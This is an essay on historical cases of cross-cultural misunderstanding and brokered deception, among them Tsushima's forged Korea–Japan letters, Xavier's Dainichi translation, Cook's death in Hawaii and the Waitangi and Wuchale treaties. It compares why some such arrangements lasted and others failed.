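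Each government wanted the other to make the first move. The Tokugawa family, which took power in Japan after Hideyoshi's death and ruled as shoguns, wanted Korean embassies to visit. According to Shim's *Early Modern Korea-Japan Relation Reference*, the shogunate saw these visits as foreign recognition that helped justify the family's hereditary rule. Korea had just suffered an unprovoked invasion and would not send an embassy unless Japan's ruler first wrote to ask for peace.

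Korea sent two envoys in 1604, the monk Yujŏng and the diplomat Son Munuk. They carried a letter to the lord of Tsushima from Sŏng Imun, an official in the Korean ministry that dealt with foreign relations. Sŏng explained that Korea had consulted Ming China, which had fought on its side in the war. A Chinese governor had replied that full reconciliation would have to wait, but that Tsushima's merchants could come and trade for the time being.

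The Sō passed an altered version to the shogunate. Cheng (2022), in *Diplomacy and Kingship*, compared the surviving copies and found that Tsushima had deleted five passages. The deletions removed the permission to trade and references to the Korean captives whom Tsushima had sent home, its negotiations with Korea, and its threats that the shogunate might attack. Araki Kazunori had earlier pointed to a sentence that appears only in the shogunate's copies, in which the writer is pleased to explain matters to the shogunate. Tsushima also withheld a separate Korean edict that permitted the trade. The shogunate first learned of it in 1635.

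The shogunate therefore knew nothing of the threats made in its name or the trade its vassal had secured. In 1606, Tsushima delivered a letter to Korea in which Tokugawa Ieyasu appeared to ask for peace as "king of Japan". Most historians think the Sō forged or at least rewrote it. Korea sent an embassy with a reply in 1607, and the Sō changed the reply so that Korea seemed to have written first. Each government could now believe that the other had approached it. When further embassies came in 1617 and 1624, Tsushima altered letters again, adding "king" to the shogun's title because the Koreans expected it and the shogunate would not use it.

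Korean officials had doubts about the letter of 1606, which had arrived suspiciously quickly. They had also demanded the men who had robbed Korean royal tombs during the war, and Tsushima sent two prisoners who denied having been near the tombs. The Korean court executed them and sent the embassy anyway. It wanted its captives back and a quiet southern coast, and it could get both without establishing who had written the letter. The interpretation that Japan had asked for peace was useful to Korea even if some officials didn't believe it.

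At the same time, Korea was managing China's impression of events. Its king wrote to Beijing in late 1603 about reopening trade, but he included the subject in a long message that warned of the danger from Japan and asked for a Chinese military commissioner. The envoy who carried the message discussed the commissioner with Chinese officials but did not mention the trade. Cheng shows that Korea allowed the trade in 1604 without reporting it, and that Chinese records date the permission to 1609. Yet when Tsushima asked for more ships or a route to China, Korean officials replied that they could decide nothing without Chinese approval. This was a convenient excuse because China did have power over Korean policy.

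A quarrel in Tsushima exposed the forgeries. The Yanagawa family served the Sō but also held land from the shogunate. Yanagawa Shigeoki, who became head of the family in the early seventeenth century, wanted to leave the Sō and serve the shogun directly. The dispute reached the shogunate's court in 1631. Late in 1634, with the case still undecided, Shigeoki revealed that Tsushima had been forging diplomatic letters. The shogunate halted all traffic with Korea until the trial was over, and the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu personally questioned Sō Yoshinari, the lord of Tsushima.

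If the embassies had come in response to forged letters, they were doubtful evidence of foreign recognition. Iemitsu nevertheless ruled for Yoshinari in 1635 and banished Shigeoki, who died in exile in 1684. Shim notes that in such disputes the shogunate often punished the lord as well, for failing to control his vassal, so a full acquittal was rare. The verdict also ordered Yoshinari to get Korea to send another embassy that year or the next, which explains much of this leniency. The shogun needed the Sō because they had the contacts in Korea, and he also had an interest in backing lords against disobedient vassals.

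It is unclear how much Yoshinari knew. The trial record comes from the Sō family's own archive and contains none of Shigeoki's testimony. Its first sentence blames his defeat on his own failings.

The shogunate then repaired the system by assigning learned Buddhist monks from leading Zen temples to draft the letters, with three men taking turns on duty. The monks had to keep a copy of every letter and get the shogunate's approval for it. Yoshinari had asked for this supervision within weeks of the verdict, presumably to show that he had nothing more to hide, but the officials took about four months to send him full instructions. Under the new checks, a letter telling Korea how the trial had ended spent some eight months in review.

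These measures limited the broker's opportunity to deceive. The Sō still carried the letters, but the shogunate could now compare what arrived with what it had approved. It also removed a reason for the forgeries by adopting a new title for the shogun, *taikun* ("great prince"), so that nobody in Tsushima had to insert the word "king". The next Korean embassy arrived in 1636, and the Sō kept handling relations with Korea until the 1870s.

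In Korea, the two characters of the new title, *taikun*, were the title of a king's son. In 1711 the shogun's adviser Arai Hakuseki objected that this made the shogun look like a subject of the Korean king, and had the letters address him as "king" again. After a new shogun came to power, the embassy of 1719 went back to *taikun*.

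## Historical cases that broke down

Four other arrangements broke down within months or years. A Catholic mission to Japan lost most of its first two years' work. People died in the other three cases, in Hawaii, New Zealand and Ethiopia, though historians disagree about how much the misunderstandings were to blame.

### Francis Xavier in Japan, 1549–51

Francis Xavier, one of the founders of the Jesuit order, landed at Kagoshima in southern Japan on 15 August 1549. He spoke no Japanese and relied on an interpreter called Anjirō. *The Christianization of Kyushu* (Glowark, 2020) recounts that Anjirō killed a man in Kagoshima in 1546 and escaped on a Portuguese ship. The ship's captain, a friend of Xavier's, told Anjirō about Christianity. Anjirō was baptised at Goa in India and returned home as a missionary three years after the killing.

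Anjirō was a broker, as the lords of Tsushima later were, but he did not know he was misleading anyone. According to App's *St. Francis Xavier's Discovery of Japanese Buddhism*, the trouble began before the party sailed, when Anjirō described Japanese religion to the Jesuits in Christian terms. It sounded so familiar that Xavier suspected the Gospel had already reached Japan. Once in Japan, Anjirō put Christian ideas into Buddhist terms. He called the soul *tamashii* and hell *jigoku*. For God he used *hotoke*, "Buddha", or more specifically Dainichi, the Great Sun Buddha, whom his own Shingon sect revered as the source of the universe. He could not read the Buddhist scriptures to check these choices. He also translated the missionaries' instructions, which they read aloud in public without understanding the words. According to *Adapting Language to Culture* (2012), Xavier went through the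 streets with his translator shouting "Pray to Dainichi!"

The Japanese had good reason to take Xavier for a Buddhist. He had come from India, the Buddha's homeland, and people called him and his companions men of Tenjiku, the Japanese name for India. The Japanese were used to competing sects, and his teaching looked like another one, devoted to Dainichi alone.

Xavier expected the monks to persecute him, and their friendliness surprised him. "They take great delight in hearing about the things of God," he wrote that November. Ninshitsu, a Zen abbot of about eighty, became "an amazingly good friend". Years later a disciple of Ninshitsu reportedly told another Jesuit that he would have liked to understand Xavier's preaching, but had lacked an interpreter.

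In the spring of 1551 Xavier won over Ōuchi Yoshitaka, the ruler of Yamaguchi, with presents he had meant for the emperor. Yoshitaka let him preach and gave him the use of a monastery. The permit survives in a version issued by Yoshitaka's successor in 1552. It allowed monks from the western regions to found a community at the Daidō temple to spread *buppō*, the Buddhist teaching. The Jesuits printed the permit in Europe with a Portuguese translation between the lines, and rendered *buppō* as the law "that produces Saints".

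Some historians have accused the Jesuits of posing as Buddhists to get the permit. App rejects this because in the spring of 1551 neither side knew there was anything to hide. Krämer (2010) adds in *This Deus is a Fool's Cap Buddha* that the ruler could hardly have worded the permit differently, since the only religious vocabulary he had was full of Buddhist terms.

Accounts differ on how Xavier learned that Dainichi was not a personal god. Luís Fróis, who wrote a history of the mission decades later, described a meeting at Yamaguchi where Shingon monks told Xavier that his law and theirs differed in language and dress but had the same content. Tollini (2018), in *Translation During the Christian Century in Japan*, also writes that the monks' warm welcome made Xavier suspicious. App distrusts Fróis's story of a sudden revelation and gives more credit to educated converts, who explained the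 sects to the Jesuits, and to the lay brother Juan Fernández, whose Japanese was improving. The two accounts are compatible, since the monks may have given Xavier a reason to ask and the converts could have answered him. By mid-September 1551 the missionaries were using the Latin word *Deus* instead of Dainichi, and the Shingon monks no longer welcomed them. Opponents soon pointed out that *Deus* sounded like *daiuso*, Japanese for "big lie".

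The mistake had undone nearly two years of work, during which the mission had baptised only a few hundred people. But the misunderstanding had ended only for the Jesuits. That same September a Zen abbot told Yoshitaka that Shingon was the only Buddhist sect in India, a claim the abbot can only have got from Xavier's party. In 1560 a Japanese convert who worked with the Jesuits wrote from Kyoto that Shingon monks still said the Christians taught Dainichi, while three other sects each identified the Christian God with one of its own figures or concepts. Krämer warns against taking a missionary's report of Buddhist opinion at face value, but the permit of 1552 also suggests that the confusion outlasted the change of word.

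The other borrowed words caused trouble too. In the autumn of 1551, Fernández took notes as the Jesuits debated visitors to their house in Yamaguchi. Cosme de Torres, whom Xavier had left in charge, wrote that "great labyrinths had revealed themselves." The Jesuits said the soul in its body was like a jewel buried in dirt and could not see *hotoke* from there. The Zen visitors agreed, and added that human souls were God because they had no body and were neither born nor died. App explains that this is a standard Zen teaching, that mind is Buddha. The Jesuits replied that some people are evil, so their souls could not be God, and the discussion of that point ended there.

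In 1555 the missionary Baltasar Gago counted more than fifty Japanese words that could do damage. One was *jūmonji*, the character for "ten", which the Jesuits used for the cross because of its shape. Careless listeners thought that the cross and the character were the same thing. Gago thought the missionaries could either explain each word every time they used it or replace it. His superior approved a reform the next year, and over the following decades Portuguese and Latin terms replaced much of the Japanese vocabulary in the catechism. Converts already had an idea of *tamashii* ("soul"), but those who had never heard *anima* had to ask what it meant. Tollini found that books for ordinary believers mostly kept the foreign words, but the Jesuits' Latin dictionary of 1595 still translated God with terms such as *tentō*, "the way of heaven".

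Better communication also brought new quarrels. Buddhist monks and nuns offered to rescue the dead from hell, but the Jesuits taught that nobody could. Converts now understood that this meant their own parents could not be rescued, and Xavier wrote that "many weep for their dead."

The mission survived partly because it had never depended on the Shingon monks. Local rulers hoped that missionaries would attract Portuguese ships, and visitors came to ask about comets, eclipses and the shape of the earth. When Japan's rulers ordered the missionaries out in 1587 and again in 1614, they knew that Christianity was not a form of Buddhism. The 1587 edict accused the missionaries of violating the law of the Buddha.

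### Captain Cook in Hawaii, 1779

The British navigator James Cook anchored in Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, on 17 January 1779. Huge crowds greeted his two ships, and priests led him through ceremonies at their temple. He left on 4 February, came back a week later with a broken mast, and died in a fight on the beach on 14 February.

Marshall Sahlins drew his idea of "parallel encoding" from this case. He explains both Cook's welcome and his killing by the Makahiki, a Hawaiian festival that lasted about four months each year. During the festival, priests carried an image of the god Lono clockwise around the island for 23 days. People brought tribute, war stopped, and canoes stayed ashore. At the end, the king took the land back and Lono departed until the next year. Cook arrived off the coast during the festival season and sailed almost completely around the island, also clockwise.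 According to Sahlins, the Hawaiians received him as Lono. The British thought that friendly people who honoured their captain were giving them food and respect.

The two interpretations led to the same behaviour as long as Cook kept roughly to Lono's timetable. In early February the king, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and his chiefs kept asking when the ships would leave, and Lieutenant James King wrote that they "seemed well pleas'd that it was to be soon" (quoted in Sahlins 1989, *Captain Cook at Hawaii*). Then a gale damaged the *Resolution*'s foremast. The British considered it ordinary seamanship to return to a known harbour for repairs, but if Sahlins is right, the king thought Lono had come back after his season was over and might be challenging him for the land.

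This time the reception was cool, and on the night of 13 February someone stole a large boat from one of the ships. Cook went ashore with armed marines to take the king hostage for its return, as he had done with chiefs on other islands. A crowd gathered, and word came that the British had killed a chief across the bay. Cook fired, and the crowd killed him and four marines. About seventeen Hawaiians died in the fight, and more died in the following days, when sailors burned houses near the bay, including those of priests who had stayed friendly. An essay in The New York Review of Books summarises Sahlins's view that the Hawaiians killed Cook as a god because he "returned to Hawaii in the wrong way at the wrong time".

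But the killing can easily be explained without invoking a god. Armed foreigners were trying to kidnap a king in front of his people and had just shot a chief.

The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere went further in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He argued that Europeans had invented the story of Cook's divinity because they liked to think that "savages" took them for gods. He thought Hawaiians knew that Cook was a man, and deified him only after his death, when it suited them in local power struggles. He found Sahlins's account demeaning to Hawaiians. According to Lukes (2012), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, Obeyesekere also held that all cultures share a practical rationality, while Sahlins held that different cultures have different ones. Lukes prefers Sahlins's interpretation of the Hawaiians but rejects his claim about rationality. That seems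 sensible, because people who expected Lono to arrive by sea in that season did not need a special kind of logic to think he had come.

Sahlins had already answered a similar challenge in 1989, when three Danish scholars argued that Hawaiians educated by missionaries had made Cook into Lono in the 1830s. His best evidence comes from journals that Cook's own officers and men kept:

- Off Maui, about seven weeks before the ships anchored at Kealakekua, a man in a red feather cloak came out and asked for "our Arrona", apparently a form of Lono. No priest at Kealakekua could yet have given Cook the name.
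- After the killing, two priests defied the chiefs and smuggled a piece of Cook's body out to the *Resolution*. One of them wept for Lono, and they asked when he would return. William Bligh, who was on the voyage and hated King, called the report absurd, but two other journals support it.
- About fifteen men kept notes on trade with the islanders. They recorded no fish at all between 26 November and 4 January, when fishing should have been forbidden for much of the time. Then albacore appeared, just as the ban should have ended.

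The calendar is a weaker part of the case than the missing fish. Hawaiian months followed the moon, and no journal gives the Hawaiian month in which Cook arrived. Sahlins finds two possible datings of the festival and prefers the one that better matches what Cook's men saw, so he cannot count every match as independent support. Even on that dating, the god's movements did not match the ships'. He also allows that the Hawaiians may have added a month or changed the ritual to suit Cook. With that much freedom, he could fit the festival to many different voyages.

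In 1995 Sahlins replied to Obeyesekere with a book, *How "Natives" Think*. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of its main charges was that Obeyesekere silenced Hawaiian witnesses by dismissing their testimony as tainted by Western influence. *Aloha, aloha*, in the London Review of Books, calls the choice between the two men "deceptively simple". Pinney, another anthropologist, found Sahlins's book persuasive but thought the issues too complex for anyone to win outright.

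Part of the dispute may come from translation. According to the newsletter Happy Dancing, the historian Noenoe Silva points out that the Hawaiian word *akua* can mean any being of immense power, including a living person. So Hawaiians could have called Cook an *akua* without believing he was a god in the English sense. Europeans who translated *akua* as "god" made the same kind of mistake as Anjirō.

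Isaac Reed has suggested that Cook partly understood the role. Cook let the priests wrap him in red cloth and lead him through a long ceremony, and he copied their gestures when asked. He probably realised that they were giving him an unusual honour and that he would keep receiving food if he cooperated. He would not have known from this when the honour expired, and that partial understanding may have made him more confident about going ashore to seize a king.

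The two sides made a limited peace within days. Hawaiians returned some of Cook's bones, his crew buried them in the bay, and the ships left on 22 February. Cook's reputation recovered. When the fur trader John Meares left Hawaii in 1787, crowds surrounded the ship asking to go to "Britanee". Kamehameha, who later united the islands, kept Cook's bones in a temple and cultivated trade with the Europeans.

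### The Treaty of Waitangi, 1840

On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in northern New Zealand, more than forty Māori chiefs signed a treaty with William Hobson, who represented Queen Victoria. Hobson and his helpers had drafted it in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward had translated it overnight. More than 500 chiefs signed copies that year, and all but 39 of those chiefs signed a copy in Māori.

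| Provision | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen *te kāwanatanga katoa*, complete government, over their lands |
| Article 2, what the chiefs keep | "Full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *Te tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over lands, villages and everything they treasure |
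| Article 2, land sales | The Crown alone may buy land from Māori | Chiefs who wish to sell will sell to the Queen, with no clear ban on other buyers |
| Article 3 | Royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Royal protection and the same rights as the people of England |

The third article matches closely, but the first two do not. *Kāwanatanga* comes from *kāwana*, the Māori form of "governor". Māori knew the word from the Bible, where Pontius Pilate was a *kāwana*, and from the governors of New South Wales. *Rangatiratanga* comes from *rangatira*, "chief", and *tino* strengthens it. The British believed they had acquired sovereignty and left Māori their property. A chief who relied on the Māori text could believe the Queen would send a governor, mainly to control her unruly subjects, while he kept his authority over his own land and people. Nōpera Panakareao, a chief in the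 far north, told his people that the shadow of the land would go to the Queen and the substance would stay with them. Within a year or so he reportedly said it was the other way round.

At first the difference had little effect on most Māori. New Zealand had about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori in 1840, and the governor could seldom enforce British law far from the new towns. Hōne Heke, the first chief to sign at Waitangi, was among the first to be affected. In 1844 and 1845 he and his followers repeatedly cut down the flagstaff that flew the British flag at Kororāreka, and a war followed in the north.

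By the end of the 1850s settlers outnumbered Māori and wanted more land. In 1859 a man named Te Teira offered to sell the government a block at Waitara, on the west coast of the North Island. Wiremu Kīngi, the senior chief there, refused to allow it. The governor treated the sale as a matter between the Crown and the owners, but Kīngi was exercising a chief's authority over his people's land, which the Māori text of Article 2 guaranteed and the English text did not mention. In 1860 troops moved in to enforce the purchase, and fighting began. In 1863 the government invaded the Waikato, where several tribes had chosen a Māori king, and later confiscated more than a million acres there. The wars lasted until 1872 and killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them Māori.

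The translation can't explain all of this. Confiscation broke the English text's promise of undisturbed possession as clearly as it broke the Māori text's promise, and the settlers would have wanted as much land even if the translation had been perfect.

The best evidence that the difference was deliberate comes from 1835, when Williams translated a declaration of independence by northern chiefs. For "sovereign power and authority" he used *kīngitanga*, "kingship", and *mana*, which covers authority and prestige. He kept *kāwanatanga* for the lesser "function of government", so he had stronger words available when he translated the treaty. Few chiefs would have signed away their *mana*, and Williams wanted them to sign because he thought British rule would protect them from worse. He also owned a good deal of land.

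However, Williams had one night to translate the treaty, and Māori had no exact equivalent for the European legal concept of sovereignty. He later wrote that he had avoided English expressions with no Māori equivalent while keeping the spirit of the treaty. The lawyer and historian Ned Fletcher argued in *The English Text of the Treaty of Waitangi* (2022) that the British officials behind the treaty meant a sovereignty that would leave the tribes governing themselves, so the English and Māori texts largely agree and there was less to hide. The declaration of 1835 makes it likely that Williams knowingly chose the milder word, but it does not show that he meant to deceive anyone. No document by Hobson shows that Hobson knew of the difference.

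For more than a century the Crown mostly acted on its own interpretation. In 1877 a chief justice called the treaty's cession of sovereignty "a simple nullity". Serious efforts at repair began in 1975, when Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori claims and consider both texts. Laws and courts came to refer to the treaty's "principles", which let them apply it without choosing between the two texts. In 1987 the Court of Appeal held that the Crown and Māori must treat each other reasonably and in good faith, as partners do. From the 1990s governments apologised to many tribes and paid compensation.

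In November 2014 the tribunal found that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. It concluded that they had agreed to share power with a governor, and that Hobson had stressed protection when he explained the treaty to them. The tribunal drew no conclusion about whether the Crown has sovereignty today, and the government replied that the Crown plainly does.

People then began to dispute the principles themselves. ACT, a small party in the coalition government, proposed a law to define them. Under it, Parliament would have full power to govern, and Māori would have rights different from everyone else's only where a treaty settlement had granted them. Tens of thousands of people marched against the bill in November 2024, and Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025. Later that year the coalition ended the legal duty of school boards to give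 effect to the treaty. It was also reviewing references to the principles in other laws, and the argument continued into 2026, an election year. Both sides now know that the texts differ, and they openly disagree about how to respond.

### The Treaty of Wuchale, 1889

Menelik II became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, after his predecessor died in battle. He wanted weapons and foreign recognition, and Italy wanted to expand from its foothold on the Red Sea coast. On 2 May that year, Menelik signed a treaty of friendship at Wuchale with Count Pietro Antonelli, an Italian envoy who had known him for years. The treaty was in Amharic and Italian, and under Article 19 both versions were official.

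Article 17 concerned Ethiopia's dealings with other governments. In the Amharic version, Emperor Menelik *could* use the Italian government's help in these dealings. In the Italian version, he *consents* to use it (*consente di servirsi*) for all of them. Menelik understood the article as an offer he could decline, but Italy took it as a promise to conduct all his foreign affairs through Rome, and told the other European powers so in October 1889. Most of them accepted that Ethiopia was now an Italian protectorate, although neither version contained the word "protectorate".

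As long as Menelik chose to go through Rome, his behaviour fitted both versions of the treaty. The difference between them showed when he wrote directly to Queen Victoria and other rulers to announce his coronation. Britain replied in early 1890 that it would communicate with him through Italy. That September he wrote to King Umberto of Italy that he had agreed to accept Italian help as a friend and had never bound himself to use it.

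An attempt to resolve the dispute made it worse. Antonelli returned to Ethiopia and in February 1891 signed a new agreement that he believed left Article 17 in place, but the Amharic version cancelled the article. When he found out, he broke off the talks and left the country. Menelik renounced the whole treaty in 1893, but Italy held to its claim and later pushed south from Eritrea, its colony on the coast.

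Menelik's army met the Italians near Adwa on 1 March 1896 and destroyed most of their force. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, roughly a third of them Eritrean, along with several thousand Ethiopians. The Italian government fell within days. Under a peace treaty signed that October, Italy gave up the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's full independence, but it kept Eritrea.

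The case for deliberate deception is stronger here than at Waitangi. In 1964 the historian Sven Rubenson compared the two versions and concluded that Antonelli had deceived Menelik. Antonelli had spent about ten years in the country and knew some Amharic, and his government acted on the Italian wording within months. Control of a country's foreign policy was also too large a concession to include by accident. The Italian historian Carlo Giglio defended Antonelli and argued with Rubenson in print. An Ethiopian interpreter also worked on the treaty, so an honest translation error remains possible.

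Menelik's letters to Queen Victoria are evidence against the idea that he accepted a protectorate and then changed his mind, since he would have had little reason to write to her if he had knowingly given up direct contact with her. Whatever Antonelli intended in 1889, Italy knew by September 1890 how Menelik understood the article, so when it went to war over its claim, it could no longer believe he had accepted it.

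## What separated the lasting cases from the disasters

The seven arrangements lasted from four weeks to more than two centuries. The table counts each from its start until somebody discovered the difference or it faded away. The entries for power, need and corrections are rough judgements, since nobody measured them at the time.

| Case | Lasted | Power | Mutual need | Brokers | Small corrections | Change before the end | Who noticed | Repair |
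|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahuas and Spaniards | Over 200 years | Spain far stronger, but few Spaniards near the towns at first | Tribute for Spain, local self-rule for Nahuas | No single one | Frequent | Spaniards settled nearby and more Nahuas spoke Spanish | Apparently nobody | Yes, town by town |
| French and Great Lakes peoples | About 100 years | Roughly even | High | Chiefs who passed on French gifts | Frequent | Britain took over and cut the gifts | Both sides, over killings; the British in 1763 | Yes |
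| Korea and Japan | About 30 years | Neither could easily compel the other | High | The Sō, who forged letters | None in the open | A feud inside Tsushima | The shogunate; Korea had doubts earlier | Yes |
| Xavier in Japan | 2 years | Jesuits weak | Low with the monks, higher with rulers who wanted trade | Anjirō, unaware of his errors | Few | The Jesuits' Japanese improved | The Jesuits | Yes, by changing words |
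| Cook in Hawaii | 4 weeks | Hawaiians more numerous, British better armed | British needed supplies, then a mast | Priests | Few | The ships came back and someone stole a boat | Unclear | Partial |
| Waitangi | About 4 to 20 years, depending on the district | Māori stronger at first, settlers later | The Crown needed consent less as settlers arrived | Missionary translators | Few | Settlers outnumbered Māori and wanted land | Māori chiefs | Late and partial |
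| Wuchale | About a year | Ethiopia strong enough to win a war | Arms and recognition for Menelik, influence for Italy | Antonelli, who was Italy's own envoy | One, which failed | Menelik wrote directly to other rulers | Menelik | Only after the war |

### Explanations and the cases against them

White thought a middle ground needed a rough balance of power, and the Great Lakes fit this well. People who can't compel each other have to put up with behaviour they find strange. But the longest-lasting of the seven arrangements was between conquerors and conquered. Ethiopia was strong enough to defeat Italy, and their treaty still broke down within months. A shift in power may matter more than who has it. In most of New Zealand, the Crown could not act on the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi until settlers outnumbered Māori. Spain was powerful in Mexico throughout, but it mainly wanted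 tribute and labour, which the Nahua councils delivered under either side's interpretation.

Mutual need does not fully explain the difference either, because both sides also wanted something at Wuchale. Need gives people a reason to overlook a discrepancy, as Korea did when it sent an embassy in reply to a letter its officials doubted. It helps less when the parties want something only one of them can have. Korea could have a quiet coast while the shogun had his embassies, but Menelik and Italy could not both control Ethiopia's foreign policy. If they had understood each other perfectly in 1889, they would probably still have quarrelled, only sooner.

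Bohannan's condition was that the two systems stay apart, as they did in the Tiv moots and the Nahua towns. Around the Great Lakes, the arrangement lasted for a century even though Frenchmen lived among Native people, often in the same households.

Frequent small corrections look more promising. For instance, Mexican courts let people raise a grievance while it concerned only one debt or one field. *The Indio Ladino as a Cultural Mediator* describes how the ruler of Tepeaca seized land from the neighbouring town of Cuauhtinchan. The viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, returned the land after long litigation. Suits like this depended on *indios ladinos*, Native people who knew Spanish and could deal with both sides.

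However, Korea and Japan kept the peace for thirty years without any open correction. In Xavier's mission, the Jesuits lost the friendship of the Shingon monks when they corrected their word for God, because that friendship had rested on the mistake. Correction preserves an arrangement only if people still want it once they understand it better. Long survival may also explain the corrections in the table, rather than the reverse, since an arrangement that lasts a century has far more time to accumulate corrections than one that ends in a month.

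Brokers have the most mixed record of all. The Sō family kept two governments at peace by lying to both, but before 1592 it had let Hideyoshi believe, falsely, that Korea had submitted to him. Anjirō misled everyone even though he was honest. The danger is greatest when one broker is the only channel, because nobody else can see how far apart the two sides have drifted. The shogunate dealt with this after 1635 by having monks draft the letters and keep copies, and the Jesuits did so when one of them learned Japanese.

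The disasters may instead have happened when someone acted on a mistaken interpretation in a way that couldn't be undone, such as trying to seize a king or sending in troops. But when Dulhut shot two men at Michilimackinac in 1683, which was also irreversible, the alliance survived, apparently because both sides gave presents afterwards and each needed the other. Seven cases are enough to show that no single feature guarantees success or failure, but far too few to show how much each one contributes.

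### Duration, harm and fairness

How long an arrangement has lasted is a poor guide to how much harm its exposure will do. Xavier's lasted two years, and its end offended some monks and led to a new vocabulary. After only four weeks, Cook's ended with more than twenty people dead on a beach. The forgeries at Tsushima went on for decades, and when they were exposed, the man who had revealed them suffered most.

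The harm done when people discover a misunderstanding depends largely on what they have come to rely on by then, so one that has worked for a long time can do more harm. The shogun wanted Korean embassies as much after the trial as before it, so he had good reason to repair the system. In New Zealand, each year that the Crown acted on the English text brought more settlers and land sales, which made the mistake harder to correct.

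A lasting arrangement was not necessarily a fair one. The Nahuas kept much control over their own towns, but they had not chosen to pay tribute to Spain, and more than two centuries of stability did not make the tribute just. People at the time could see this. *Responding to the Requerimiento* quotes a sermon that the friar Antonio de Montesinos preached on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in December 1511, before Spain conquered Mexico. He asked the colonists by what right they held the Taíno, the island's people, in "such cruel and horrible servitude".

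One way to judge fairness is to ask whether the mistaken party would have agreed if it had known the truth. Korea probably would have, since it sent its embassy in 1607 despite its suspicions. Most of the chiefs who signed at Waitangi probably would not have agreed to give up their authority over their own people. By this test, the forged letters were fairer than the treaty, although the forgery was certainly deliberate and the mistranslation may not have been.

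### What the archives leave out

Most failures of working misunderstandings were probably small. A trader had a confusing exchange with a stranger and went elsewhere, or a village stopped sending envoys, and nobody wrote it down. Misunderstandings that nobody discovered are also missing from the record, which leaves long successes and famous disasters. Historians therefore can't say what share of working misunderstandings ends badly.

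The surviving records also tend to come from one side. The Nahuas are a partial exception because, as Lockhart points out, they kept everyday documents in their own language from about 1550 to 1800. But these documents begin a generation after the conquest, so the years in which the misunderstanding took shape are known mainly from Spanish accounts.

Much of what historians know about the Native peoples of the Great Lakes comes from what Frenchmen wrote. White challenges other historians to explain how they can use those letters to tell what the Frenchmen got wrong if the Frenchmen understood nothing. Historians could ask the descendants of the people described in the letters, but White objects that epidemics, war and dispossession disrupted oral traditions, and that this approach treats Native peoples as if they had not changed in three centuries. He concludes that the colonists must have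 understood a fair amount, enough to build a common world with their neighbours.

The challenge has a good answer where both sides left records. A modern historian can compare the letter that a Korean official wrote to the lord of Tsushima in 1604 with the altered version that the Sō gave the shogunate, which neither government could do at the time. Anyone who reads both languages can do the same with the two texts of Waitangi or Wuchale. Where only one side wrote, as in much of White's own evidence, the challenge still stands. A French report can show that a chief's behaviour surprised the writer, but not which of several possible things the chief had in mind.

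Calling a case a "misunderstanding" can also be too generous. The word suggests that both parties were honest and failed to understand each other, and a government that has taken someone's land or sovereignty has an obvious interest in describing events that way. It may be impossible to know what people intended in 1840 or 1889, but the archives often record what people did after being told of the difference. The Jesuits gave up the word Dainichi, to their own disadvantage, whereas Italy kept pressing its claim for more than five years after Menelik's letter.

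### The peace talks of 1593–96

People can draw the wrong lesson even from a well-documented case. Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592 as a step toward conquering China. By 1593 Chinese and Korean forces had driven his army back, and the Japanese and Chinese armies were both struggling to feed themselves. Negotiations began, led mainly by Shen Weijing for the Ming, China's ruling dynasty, and the general Konishi Yukinaga for Japan.

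Their governments wanted very different terms. Hideyoshi's demands included half of Korea, a daughter of the Chinese emperor as his wife and the return of trade with China, according to Marino and González Bolado (2022), in *De cómo vio Taico los embajadores de la China*. The Ming court wanted every Japanese soldier out of Korea, and in return it offered Hideyoshi the title "king of Japan", which would make him the emperor's vassal. Li, in *Late Ming and Hideyoshi's Nippon*, notes that the court granted the title but refused the tribute missions that would have come with it, which were the official route to trade. Shen and Konishi both filtered what they passed on, hoping each side would accept the compromises once they were in place.

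In the familiar story, Hideyoshi learned what the title meant only when a monk read the emperor's edict to him at Osaka in 1596. Konishi had begged the monk to disguise its meaning, but the monk refused. Hideyoshi was furious at being made a vassal and ordered a second invasion. The lesson seems to be that the war resumed because an accurate translation exposed a difference in interpretation that two brokers had hidden.

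Craig, in *Visions of China, Korea, and Japan in the East Asian War 1592-1598*, uses the diaries of two Korean envoys to tell a different story. The envoys, Hwang Shin and Pak Hongjang, went to Japan in 1596 alongside the Chinese ambassadors. An earthquake had wrecked the castle where Hideyoshi planned to receive everyone. Pak's diary says Hideyoshi was so delighted by the news of their arrival that he would not wait for another hall. But within days he was complaining that Korea had sent its envoys late and without a prince, and he refused to see them.

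Hideyoshi then accepted the title from the Chinese. Several days later Shen raised withdrawal from Korea in a letter because he was afraid to do it face to face. According to Hwang's diary, the great outburst came at this point and was directed at Korea. Hideyoshi reportedly said of the Chinese, who had at least sent envoys to invest him, "I tolerate it for the time being."

Hideyoshi's anger makes sense given what he believed about Korea. A Korean embassy had come in 1590 to congratulate him on uniting Japan. Braddick (2024) explains in *A Shortcut to a Dead End* that he took the visit as an oath of loyalty, while the Koreans thought they had promised nothing. The Sō had helped keep up the pretence. So when Korea resisted his army, Hideyoshi saw a rebellious vassal, and now China was asking him to let the rebels go unpunished. The dangerous misunderstanding behind the talks concerned Korea's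 status more than his own.

Craig's evidence has weak points. Neither Korean envoy met Hideyoshi or reached Osaka. Hwang heard about the outburst in the middle of the night from Yanagawa Shigenobu, a Tsushima man who was working with Konishi for peace. Damage to Pak's diary has destroyed nearly everything he wrote about the crucial days. Hwang also wanted to look brave, since his enemies at court were accusing him of failure. But he had no obvious reason to invent an outburst against Korea. His government feared that China would blame Korea for the collapse and withhold further help, and his account made that more likely.

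A Jesuit report that Luís Fróis finished in December 1596 supports the same order of events. He describes Hideyoshi happily putting on the Chinese robes and giving a banquet. Hideyoshi becomes enraged later, after the ambassadors have left Osaka and asked him to demolish his forts in Korea and pardon the Koreans. Fróis doesn't mention a monk reading out the edict. Marino and González Bolado still include that scene in their account, and suggest that Fróis left it out to protect Konishi, who was a Christian. This is possible, since Fróis admired Konishi, but it treats the absence of the scene as evidence of a cover-up.

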